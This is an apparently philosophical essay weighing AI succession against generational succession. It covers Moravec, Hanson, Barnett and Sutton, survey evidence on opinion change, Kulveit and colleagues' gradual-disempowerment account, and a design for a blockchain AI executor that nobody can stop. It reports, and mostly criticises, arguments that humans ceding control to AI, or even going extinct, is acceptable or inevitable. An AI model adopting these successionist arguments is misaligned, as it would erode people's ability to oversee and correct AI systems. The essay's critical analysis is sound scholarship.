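# Forced and Chosen Succession: Mortality and the Comparison Between AI and the Next Generation

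## Why compare AI with the next generation, and where does death come in?

AI succession is the passing of most influence from humans to AI systems. Influence here means the power to affect collective outcomes through decisions, resources, work or ideas, and people can lose it without dying. Successionists are people who think that AI succession would be good, or that people should welcome it. One argument for their view compares it with generational succession, in which each human generation passes its influence to a younger one. The young never share all the values of the old, yet hardly anybody regards this as a catastrophe. According to this argument, people therefore shouldn't dread passing their influence to AI systems they have made.

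The strongest version of the comparison starts from mortality. Everyone now alive, including a child born this year, will almost certainly be dead within about 120 years, the present limit of human life. Whoever runs the world after that will have values that nobody today chose, and some of those values would probably appal people today. So someone who objects to AI because strangers with strange values will inherit the world is objecting to something that would happen even without AI.

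To resist this, one has to find a difference between the two kinds of heir or between the two ways of inheriting. Most of the debate is about the heirs, but the objection from mortality is that the old hand over influence because they die, whereas people who cede it to AI could have kept it. "Exit" means that those who hold influence leave, by dying or by stepping down. "Admission" means that newcomers are given a share of influence, whether or not anyone leaves.

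### Mind children and descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the comparison its best-known image in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He described humans as having two lines of inheritance, genes and culture. People store culture in their nervous systems, in libraries and increasingly in computers, but it still depends on living humans to keep it going. Once machines can manage their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, he argued, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without human help, leaving the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec counts the machines as progeny because they continue the cultural line, though not the genetic one.

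Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research in the 1980s and early 1990s, took the image literally in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), calling future AIs "literally our descendants". By "genes" he means whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and of those who come after, and he argues that for at least ten thousand years most of that has been culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems a large share of human culture, from art and friendship to law and markets, so the systems inherit human "genes" in his sense. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so fighting descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space would one day outnumber and dominate those who stayed.

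Critics complained that calling AI systems our descendants was a metaphor. Hanson replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that in the general theory of selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes and that resembles it, including in its tendencies. Even pebbles that a kicked pebble sets rolling qualify, though they have little value as descendants. Some of his readers answered that people love particular children and feel for other humans because of what they share with them, but nobody loves descendants as such, so using the word more broadly doesn't extend that affection. They seem right. Even if we accept Hanson's definition, it doesn't establish what anyone owes to a descendant, and natural selection favoring an attitude is no reason to adopt it. Hanson also ranks descendants higher the more they inherit, need support and spread, and the less they hurt other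 descendants, so AI systems that pushed human children aside would do badly on the last criterion.

Hanson's other claim, that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, is harder to dismiss. He argues that human cultures are malleable and that their values have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. Human descendants would then become strangers too, while their elders are still alive.

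As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's accusation, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and rob them, and more likely to build a future with no value in it. Hanson denies both, which leaves partiality towards one's own group as the explanation for the fear. Carlsmith finds the denial under-argued. Training a system to fit into a human economy does not show that it has anything like human values, and the laws that now protect people may not bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power. But in *An even deeper atheism*, he also asks why other humans wouldn't ruin the future too, if a slight difference in values is enough to ruin it once a powerful agent pursues those values to the limit. He does not conclude that people should relax about AI. If later humans really were going to hold values that present humans would find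 horrifying even after full reflection, that would be a reason to steer the future more, even though the thought of such steering is uncomfortable.

### Barnett's argument: everyone now alive will die anyway

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts death at the centre. His argument goes in five steps.

1. Call the set of all humans now alive "shumanity", and keep "humanity" for all humans who could ever exist, future generations among them.
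2. In the normal course of events every member of shumanity grows old and dies, and the particular values of those people go with them.
3. This does not end everything of value, because new people with values of their own take over.
4. If AIs replaced shumanity, everyone now alive would likewise be gone, and something would likewise take their place and carry on some form of value.
5. So it is not obvious that replacement by AIs would be much worse than replacement by later humans.

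Barnett is not cheerful about any of this. He regards the death of everyone now alive as a great loss in both cases, says outright that it would not be fine if everyone died, and allows that specifically human values might disappear in the AI case. His claim is comparative, and he makes it from an impartial utilitarian standpoint, which counts the good in the world without asking whose it is. Nor does he have just any artificial mind in view. He means the systems that developers will actually build, using human data and human methods of training. (He also thinks that a pause in AI development would cost people now alive a great deal, but that is a separate argument.)

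The usual reply is that children share genes and an upbringing with their parents, and that this ties their values to those of the older generation far more reliably than training ties an AI's. The argument has two other weaknesses, both concerning death. First, Step 4 treats being gone as the same loss whenever it comes. A woman of thirty whom an AI system kills next year loses perhaps fifty years that ordinary generational succession would have left her, so the two cases are equivalent for humanity only if the AIs wait for people to die in their own time. Second, the death of each generation may itself be a horror that people have grown used to because they could do nothing about it. If so, showing that succession by AI is not much worse does little to recommend it.

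### Loss of influence, loss of numbers, extinction

Some of the confusion in this debate arises because writers use the word "succession" for three different events. Humans may lose influence but live on, perhaps very comfortably, while AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. They may become a small minority among minds. Or they may go extinct. Strictly, succession means only the loss of influence, which can happen with or without either of the others.

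Moravec's phrases about usurpation sound like extinction, but he also described something much milder. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he talked to Blair about lowering the retirement age to birth and so retiring the entire human race. Retired people lose influence but stay alive. In Hanson's picture of Earth and space, the people in space come to dominate through numbers because space is bigger, and nobody on Earth has to die for that to happen. He thinks minds displaced by newer ones might live off their investments at the margin of society, though he does not promise it. Barnett compares generational turnover with extinction.

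People who hold the view today tend to want humans to lose influence and would accept extinction as a result. Sigal Samuel, who reported Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were people from think tanks that work on American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her that he was at peace with humans not surviving, because AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. This repeats Moravec's idea of cultural inheritance. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, explicitly compares AI to children in the press essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Samuel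 concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Her evidence shows that some people inside the leading companies hold it, but not how many, because the organisers chose the guests and not every guest agreed with the view.

In *Against Against Handover* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes "true successionism" from "handoverism." True successionism, which he rejects, is the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. Handoverism is the view that human interests come first and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them best. One of his examples is an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any commander, so that no president could use it for a coup. Handoverists expect to be alive after the handover. They would give up influence as a voter gives it to a representative, only more permanently, which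 is far more like retiring than dying.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) doubts that humans would lose only their influence. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over, meaning transformed versions of themselves who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Some of them say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans (Torres's "coexistence view"), while others accept that ordinary humans would disappear (the "replacement view"). Torres thinks coexistence would collapse into replacement, since the new rulers would have no use for humans who take up space and resources. This follows only if the rulers keep nothing that is useless to them, and handoverists hope above all to build rulers who are not like that. Still, the warning is fair, because people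 who give up influence also give up the means of objecting to what comes next.

### The objection from mortality

From the start, writers who compared AI with the next generation treated death as a defect in human inheritance. Moravec observed that genes usually survive a person's death because children and relatives carry them, but too much of what the person worked to learn is lost. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that diet may lengthen life and medicine may cure one disease after another, but the body's cells make random errors in so many different ways that no simple repair scheme can correct them all.

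The objection from mortality uses death differently, as an excuse for handing over to the next generation. Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, states the intuition behind it. She does not claim that only biological humans can have moral value. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she would not choose to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that cleverer and kinder people could replace them. She could understand successionists who said that the end of humanity was inevitable and that it was some comfort that AIs would carry on. She rejects being told to choose that end and be glad of it.

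1. Death forces each generation to hand its influence to the next.
2. Nothing comparable forces people to hand their influence to AI systems.
3. People accept generational succession because death forces it on them.
4. So their acceptance of generational succession does not carry over to AI succession.

People who build AI tend to deny premise 2. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man at one of the big AI companies who expected humanity to lose its power for good. He did not want this, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he feared it less than everyone dying. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, predicts that successionist ideologies will present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The claim of inevitability matters here because the objection would fail if competition between companies and states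 left people as little choice as death does. But when someone who is helping to build AI says "we cannot stop", he is partly saying what he and his colleagues intend to do.

Premise 3 is a stronger claim than it looks. If force is only one of several reasons why people accept being succeeded by their children, the other reasons might carry over to AI, and the conclusion holds only in part. Panickssery herself can accept even very great change in humanity over time, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. These conditions concern descent and consent rather than death.

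The conclusion also does not refute Barnett's comparison of outcomes. A flood drowns the same number of people whether a storm broke the dam or an engineer opened it, but only the engineer can be blamed. Someone could agree with Barnett that the two losses are of similar size and still deny that this entitles anyone to cause the loss from AI.

One way to examine premise 3 is to ask whether someone who accepts a loss would still accept it if they could avoid it (the avoidability test). Moravec (1989) gave an early answer in *After Life*. He wrote that some people, himself included, expected human life to be greatly extended in their own lifetimes and looked forward to exploring the universe for a very long time. They found the prospect of being "grandly upstaged" by artificial progeny disappointing, and he questioned the use of a long life spent listening to machines explain their discoveries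 in baby-talk. So Moravec, who also wrote *Mind Children*, found succession less satisfactory once he imagined living on to watch it. This is only one person's view, and he minded missing the discoveries more than losing control. He wanted to join the machines and did not propose to hold them back.

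## What does death force a generation to give up?

According to the first premise of the objection from mortality, death forces each generation to hand its influence to the next. This conflates giving up influence with passing it on. Death forces a generation to give up its influence, since the dead can't vote, run a company or talk their colleagues out of a mistake. But a generation could die without leaving anyone to take over, and its influence would then lapse. For generational succession to happen, the people who hold influence must also have children, educate them and let them into the places where decisions are made, and death doesn't force them to do any of this.

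### Letting newcomers in

Falling birth rates show most plainly that death does not force a generation to have successors. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. South Korea's rate dropped below one in 2018 and has stayed there, although Koreans are as certain to die as their grandparents were. Many of them would say that housing costs and long working hours leave them little choice. Those constraints are real, but they come from a lack of money and time, and they push people towards having fewer successors.

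Mortality gives the old a motive to admit the young. A founder who knows she will die has reason to train a successor if she cares what becomes of her firm, and a country full of old people needs young doctors. But the old still decide what schools teach, at what age people may vote and how long a junior colleague waits for promotion. They can also pass over their own children and leave everything to a church.

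People also give newcomers influence when nobody is dying or retiring. In February 1971, about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum agreed to let women vote in federal elections. The electorate roughly doubled, so each man's vote then counted for about half as much as before. Campaigners had pressed for this for decades, but the men could have refused again, as they had in 1959.

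### Leaving while still alive

Removing people from power doesn't require death either. Many countries set a retirement age for judges. Cardinals lose their vote in papal elections at eighty, and since 1951 the American constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. These limits are compulsory, as death is, but people made them and can repeal them. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, while Xi Jinping held the office. The powerful cannot exempt themselves from death, which is perhaps its most distinctive feature as a way of removing them.

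Some people give up power voluntarily. George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796, when he was 64 and would very probably have won. Pope Benedict XVI resigned in 2013 and Emperor Akihito of Japan abdicated in 2019, both at 85 and because their strength was failing. The last two cases are weaker evidence that people will step down by choice, because a man of 85 who does so gives up only a few years of influence that he could no longer use well. He might have stayed if he had fifty good years ahead of him.

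Whole classes can lose influence too. Barnett's example is the aristocracy, which lost relative power because of the industrial revolution. He gives two reasons why hardly anybody now thinks this was bad. The world is not zero-sum, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off as their class declined. And there were many people besides aristocrats, most of whom gained from industrial development.

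The aristocracy's loss of power is a good example of succession without death, and a stronger one than Barnett's argument needs. Aristocrats died throughout the period, but the aristocracy had survived such deaths for centuries because titles and land passed to heirs. It lost power because land came to matter less relative to industry and trade, and because other people gained the vote.

Barnett uses the example to reassure people about AI. He argues that humans could lose relative power to AI systems and still live well on their property, as retired people live on savings, and that the law already protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of society put together. The comparison is less reassuring about protection than about wealth, because aristocrats lost ground to other humans, who lived under the same laws and wanted much the same security of life and property for themselves.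 The aristocrats did lose influence while they were still alive, but they are a poor example of people giving it up, because it is doubtful that they chose any of it. Many resisted for as long as they could, and no single duke could have stopped the railways.

### Influence that outlasts its owner

People can also keep some influence after they die. Alfred Nobel died in 1896, and his money still funds prizes under the terms of his will. James Madison, the last surviving signer of the American constitution, died in 1836, but amending the document still requires the agreement of three quarters of the states. Under a trust, trustees manage property for purposes its owner set, sometimes long after the owner's death. Judges in common-law countries grew wary of this and developed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future a dead person's arrangements can control the ownership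 of property.

All of these devices depend on living people to carry them out, and those people may refuse. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod refused and published *The Trial*. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites Brod's refusal as an example of the trust in others that every existing kind of will requires, and proposes a kind that would not require it. A living person would sign instructions and set aside money and records. Once witnesses had established the person's death, an AI agent would start up on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers so that no single owner can rewrite it or shut it down. The agent would carry out the instructions indefinitely, buying its own computing power, hiring other agents and spending no more than its endowment earned. It could move to newer AI models, but the core instructions would be fixed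 at death, and nobody could stop the agent except by a procedure that the dead person had agreed to in advance.

This is speculative design, meant to find out how people would respond to such a thing. Visitors to the project's website draft wills in a long interview with an AI interviewer, and can then rehearse them in a simulation. Hu and Long do not activate any of the wills, and they have not built an agent for anyone who has died. Some of the early requests are modest. One participant wanted an agent to keep their social media photos looking good forever, retouching them where necessary. Another, who regretted a wrong they had done, asked whether an agent that went on paying people back after their death would still count as them. It's unclear how common either wish is, because few answers have been reported and all came from people who chose to take part. The design also depends on the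 living more than it seems to, since a blockchain lasts only as long as people keep running the computers, as Hu and Long acknowledge.

The dead certainly lose the ability to notice that circumstances have changed, to answer objections and to revise their instructions. Nobel's instructions still determine how money is spent, but he cannot decide that the prizes need changing. Hu and Long point out that the judgement of trustees and courts, and sometimes disobedience like Brod's, used to make up for this loss by adapting dead people's instructions to the needs of the living. An obedient executor that never died would preserve the power of the dead without their judgement, which is arguably worse for everyone else than having them back.

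### How soon half the adults are gone

Generations replace each other gradually, though people speak as if the old left on one day and the young arrived the next. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written from Paris on 6 September 1789, Jefferson first imagined a whole generation born on the same day, reaching adulthood at 21 and dying together 34 years later. He then turned to the real situation, in which people are born and die every day, and asked how long it takes until most of the adults alive at a given moment are dead.

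For this, Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that recorded the ages at which 23,994 people died. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table, so its size and mix of ages never change. It contains 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year. He found that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, "or say 19. years as the nearest integral number".

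Fewer than half of those born reach 21 (10,675 out of 23,994). As a check on the figures, dividing the number of adults by the number who become adults each year gives an average adult life of about 32.6 years, close to the 34 years Jefferson used in his first example.

If a population keeps the same size and age profile, the time until half of today's adults have died equals the median age of adults minus the age at which adulthood starts. If adulthood starts at 20, then after *t* years the survivors among today's adults will be everyone aged 20 + *t* or older. They will number half of today's adults when 20 + *t* equals the median adult age.

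If everyone lived to exactly 80, there would be equally many people at every age from 20 to 80, the median adult would be 50, and half of the adults would be dead in 30 years. Recent American death rates, with a life expectancy at birth of about 79, also give roughly 30 years, because the people who die before 80 and those who live beyond it nearly cancel out. Adult turnover in a rich country is therefore much slower than in Jefferson's calculation, 30 years against 19, even though everyone still dies.

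In the simple population, only about one adult in sixty dies each year. When a woman turns 20, half of the people who are already adults will live at least another thirty years, so they can teach her, employ her, argue with her and see some of what she does with her share of influence. Influence probably changes hands faster than the death rate suggests, because older people hold so much of it. If all influence belonged equally to people between 50 and 80, half of its present holders would be dead in 15 years.

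### Planck's funerals

Writers who ask how much change depends on the old dying usually cite the physicist Max Planck. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it persuades those opponents. People often shorten this to the joke that science advances one funeral at a time. Elon Musk applied the idea to everyone. In a 2022 interview he said that most people don't change their minds, they just die, and that if they didn't die, society would be stuck with old ideas.

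Planck said that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Musk left out the second half. The deaths of older physicists would not have helped quantum theory at all without newly trained ones to replace them. Planck was also talking about people who had publicly opposed a particular theory, and a professor who has staked his reputation on the old physics is not a typical member of society.

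He may have been too gloomy even about scientists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. The three economists suspected that ordinary research would be a better place to look, because no new truth there is so overwhelming that scientists would suffer for resisting it. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

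To estimate what would have happened in a scientist's field if he or she had lived, Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and measured how far the two groups diverged after the death. To define the subfields that lost a star, they took each paper on which the scientist was the last author (in the life sciences, normally the head of the laboratory) during the last five years of life. A computer program then grouped each of these with the papers closest to it in subject, using keywords and the words of titles and abstracts but not who cited or worked with whom.

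Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. Non-collaborators had been writing most of the papers, so their smaller percentage rise added more papers than the collaborators' decline removed. The total rose by about 5 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Judging by citations, the extra papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

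Most of the additional work came from scientists who had not been active in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but used newer ideas, often from elsewhere, and were less likely to build on the dead star's papers. The stars seem unlikely to have kept them out directly, as only three of the 452 had recently sat on National Institutes of Health grant panels and only three had edited journals. The rise was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. This reluctance sometimes continued after the star's death, with no detectable influx where many of the star's former collaborators sat on grant panels. The economists present these comparisons as correlations, so the explanation is less secure than the basic result.

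So a star's exit did matter, and a modest version of Planck's remark holds. But several details count against the idea that science needs generations to die off. The newcomers to a subfield were not necessarily young. Many were established scientists who moved over from another topic, and a star who retired or changed subject might have made the same room for them. The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively early, and it was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, as most people do. The newcomers published in a different subfield, but they wrote no more papers overall than they would have otherwise.

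That last finding is the reason why nobody can multiply the result up to a whole society. When one star dies, outsiders come in from fields where other stars are alive. If all the stars lived on, or all died at once, there would be no such reserve of people in the same position, and the study has nothing to compare with that. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw conclusions for policy even within the life sciences, since a leading figure who keeps others out may also hold a young field together. (Whether fresher research would be reason enough for anyone to make way is a moral question in any case.)

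### Do adults change their minds?

Musk's claim was about ordinary people, and the relevant idea for them is cohort replacement, in which a population's average view changes because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, while individuals keep the views they had. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, the country's main survey of attitudes, dropped the question. Support could have fallen because people changed their minds, because those who supported the law died, or both.

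Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, approached the general problem by looking at people who answered the same questions three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They tested 183 items, on everything from abortion and race to churchgoing and evenings at a bar. A person who gives a different answer the second time may really have changed, or may have been in an odd mood or misread the question. The third answer helps to tell which. If the change was real, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people merely wobble around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Writing the answers as y₁, y₂ and y₃, Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation

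y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are. The weight φ equals 0.5 if people have settled views and moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If none of these switches had been real, about half of the switchers, 129, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people are less than 1 per cent of the sample, and φ is 0.62, which is high for this survey.

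Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items. On most items, less than 1 per cent of people seemed to change lastingly, and never more than 5 per cent. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government showed the most lasting change, but Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush in the meantime, so people were judging a different executive rather than changing their minds in the usual sense.

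Gay rights were the striking exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their own positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana had also moved a long way, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of people changing their minds about it, and they attribute most of the recent movement to cohort replacement. Age mattered less than one might expect. Younger and older adults differed consistently in how much they changed on only 22 items, and on eight of those the older adults changed more.

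These results favour Musk's view of people, but Kiley and Vaisey's test can't detect one kind of change that his claim needs to rule out. If everyone in a country changed their minds in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay the same. Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are, and four years is only a short part of an adult life.

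Later researchers have used longer records. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, drew on long-running surveys that repeatedly interview the same people and found strong evidence that people change persistently as they move through life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, thought that researchers had argued too much about whether people change and too little about how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, Edelmann and colleagues found that change within individuals is common but generally small. In the United States it was less common among college graduates than among other people, contrary to the idea that education keeps minds open. Given this later work, "they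 just die" is only a modest exaggeration.

Changes of mind that look negligible in a survey can shift average opinion as much as deaths do, provided they don't cancel one another out. Cohort replacement moves the average by the share of people replaced, multiplied by the difference between the average view of the newcomers and that of the people who died. In the population where everyone lives to 80, one adult in thirty dies and is replaced every two years. If 30 per cent of those who die supported some policy and 60 per cent of the newcomers do, average support rises by one percentage point in that time. Support would rise by the same amount if 1 per cent of adults changed their minds in the policy's favour and didn't change back.

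Cohort replacement is also not due entirely to death. Suppose 30 per cent of 100 adults support the policy, with no difference by age, and nobody changes their mind over the next thirty years. Fifty of the original adults die, fifty newcomers arrive, 60 per cent of whom support the policy, and overall support reaches 45 per cent. If the newcomers had arrived and nobody had died, support would have reached 40 per cent, so their arrival accounts for two thirds of the rise. This calculation counts each person's opinion equally, but influence is less evenly spread. Newcomers can outvote the old in a referendum while every judgeship and professorship remains occupied. Surveys of individual attitudes cannot measure how much a society's direction depends on who holds those positions, or be used to predict what long-lived people would do about it. Turnover among people who did not age would raise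 the same difficulty in a much sharper form.

The Swiss referendums suggest that living voters can sometimes change their minds faster than deaths alone would shift opinion. In 1959 only a third of the men who voted supported votes for women, and by 1971 two thirds did. Over twelve years, about a fifth of the adults in the simple population die and are replaced. Even if every man who died had been an opponent and every newcomer a supporter, support would have risen by only about 20 percentage points, but it rose by nearly 33. The estimate is rough, because turnout fell between the two votes and real Swiss men did not all live to 80. Still, many of the men who voted yes in 1971 had probably voted no in 1959.

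## Is handing influence to AI a choice, and whose?

The objection from mortality makes the questionable assumption that nothing comparable to death forces people to hand their influence to AI systems. A translator, for example, may start using AI because her competitors have and her clients will no longer pay for slower work. If she refuses, she loses the clients and somebody else uses AI anyway.

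An outcome is individually avoidable if one person, company or state could prevent it alone, and collectively avoidable if several of them could prevent it, but only by acting together. For now, death from old age is neither. AI succession could be collectively avoidable even if almost no one could prevent it alone.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. They think economies and governments serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people, for example as workers and consumers. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about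 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this need matters more than deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

The process starts when AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work and judgement. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI systems could do nearly all mental work, people would have little other work to move to. A company can copy such a system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

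Those who refuse the substitute then become less competitive. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so customers and investors leave it. The rival takes over its business, and people end up making fewer of the decisions overall, as they would have if the firm had given in. Expectations can have the same effect in advance. If students expect AI to do a certain kind of work, fewer of them train for it, and the shortage of trained people becomes another reason to use AI.

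As a result, institutions come to need people less. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies rather than from wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with states that depend on oil revenue. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what rulers dare to order, but automated forces might remove that limit. People could still vote, but a government would risk much less by ignoring them.

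Losses in one area also make it harder to repair losses in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against regulating it. A state can pay an income to people whose work has lost its market value, but this leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

In this account, the outcome can occur even if no person wants it and no AI system seeks power. It also may not feel like a loss at first. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on earlier economic simulations, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. People could therefore be most content in the years when refusing would be easiest.

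The account is an argument from incentives and includes no measurements of whether the process is under way or how fast it would go. It also depends on AI being good enough to replace people almost everywhere. Some customers will probably still want a human nurse or priest. That would protect some jobs, but it would protect human influence only if those jobs carried any. For example, a society could keep paying human footballers while AI systems ran its banks and ministries.

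### From one person to everyone

For a single person, AI succession looks about as unavoidable as death. A translator who refuses to use AI keeps control of her own sentences, but she can't keep her clients or stop the trade from changing. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to get harder outside work too, as people come to need AI systems to take part in public life the way they now need lawyers to deal with courts. But the translator can join with others and change the rules, which a dying person can't do about death.

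A company has more room to choose. It can decline to build a system or delay it, and a company with a large lead or loyal customers may survive doing so. Companies also create part of the pressure they complain about. If five firms each hurry because the others do, each can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on without it, even though those rivals are hurrying partly because of it.

States can remove some of this pressure through legislation. A law against leaving verdicts to AI would bind every court in the country, and no law firm would lose business to another by obeying it. But states also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some states give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei,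 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He observes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, can decide much more here than a small country, which controls little beyond its own use of AI.

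Humanity doesn't make decisions as a whole, so saying that it could avoid AI succession can only mean that some set of actions would prevent it, and that each action is open to whoever would have to take it. At present, no such set of actions would prevent the deaths of everyone now alive, however well people cooperate. People clearly could prevent AI succession, because AI systems still depend on them to make the chips, supply the electricity and run the training. The premise that nothing comparable to death forces people to cede influence is therefore true of humanity, partly true of companies and states, and close to false of one person.

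### When all can prevent what none can prevent alone

Handing influence to AI may hardly seem like a choice if people cannot coordinate their decisions. Whether they can depends on what each of them would gain by breaking an agreement.

Suppose ten countries can each hand their main decisions to AI. A country that does so gains 3, but all ten countries, including that one, lose 1 each because people everywhere lose some of their hold over shared affairs. If *k* other countries have handed over, a country that refuses gets −*k* and a country that joins them gets 3 − (*k* + 1) = 2 − *k*. Handing over is therefore better by 2, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have 0 if none did. A lone refuser would do even worse, at −9. No country can prevent the bad outcome by itself, but an enforceable treaty that fined each country more than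 2 for handing over would prevent it.

A race is easier to stop if each country would rather hold back as long as the others do, and hurries only for fear of being left behind. Those countries don't need the threat of a fine, only reliable evidence that the others are holding back. Much therefore depends on whether companies and governments want to win the AI race or just don't want to lose it. Kulveit and colleagues seem to expect the harder case, in which the racers want to win. They note that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it, and they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. They still propose several, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support human participation. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the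 process, but they think it is currently possible to intervene.

Governments have sometimes succeeded in controlling a dangerous technology together and sometimes failed. No country could have saved the ozone layer alone, but under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was never adopted. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), attributes that failure far more to politics than to the technology's design. AI looks more like atomic energy than like refrigerants, because states hope to gain so much from it and have no harmless replacement. But the Baruch Plan's failure was not inevitable in the way that death from old age is.

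### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who compares AI to children, thinks succession will come whatever people decide. He gave a four-premise argument for this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
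3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence, which far exceeds it.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable. Patel accepts all four premises but wants to know much more about what sort of change he is agreeing to.

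Sutton's premise about disagreement is true but too weak to support his conclusion. Governments that agreed on little else still agreed to protect the ozone layer. His argument works only if the people able to build superintelligence will never accept even one rule against letting it take over. A small number of companies and governments might agree on such a rule and follow it without sharing any idea of how to run the world.

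Researchers seem likely to understand intelligence one day if they keep working on it. The argument could do without this premise, though, since developers already train systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. The word "eventually" matters more. Succession in 2040 would take influence from people now in the middle of their careers, but succession in 2300 would not. An argument that applies equally to both dates doesn't show that anyone now alive has to give anything up.

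The premise that researchers won't stop at the human level is a forecast of what people will decide, so it cannot show that they have no choice. It is convincing only if nobody can stop every researcher, because then some will presumably continue. The argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of coordination.

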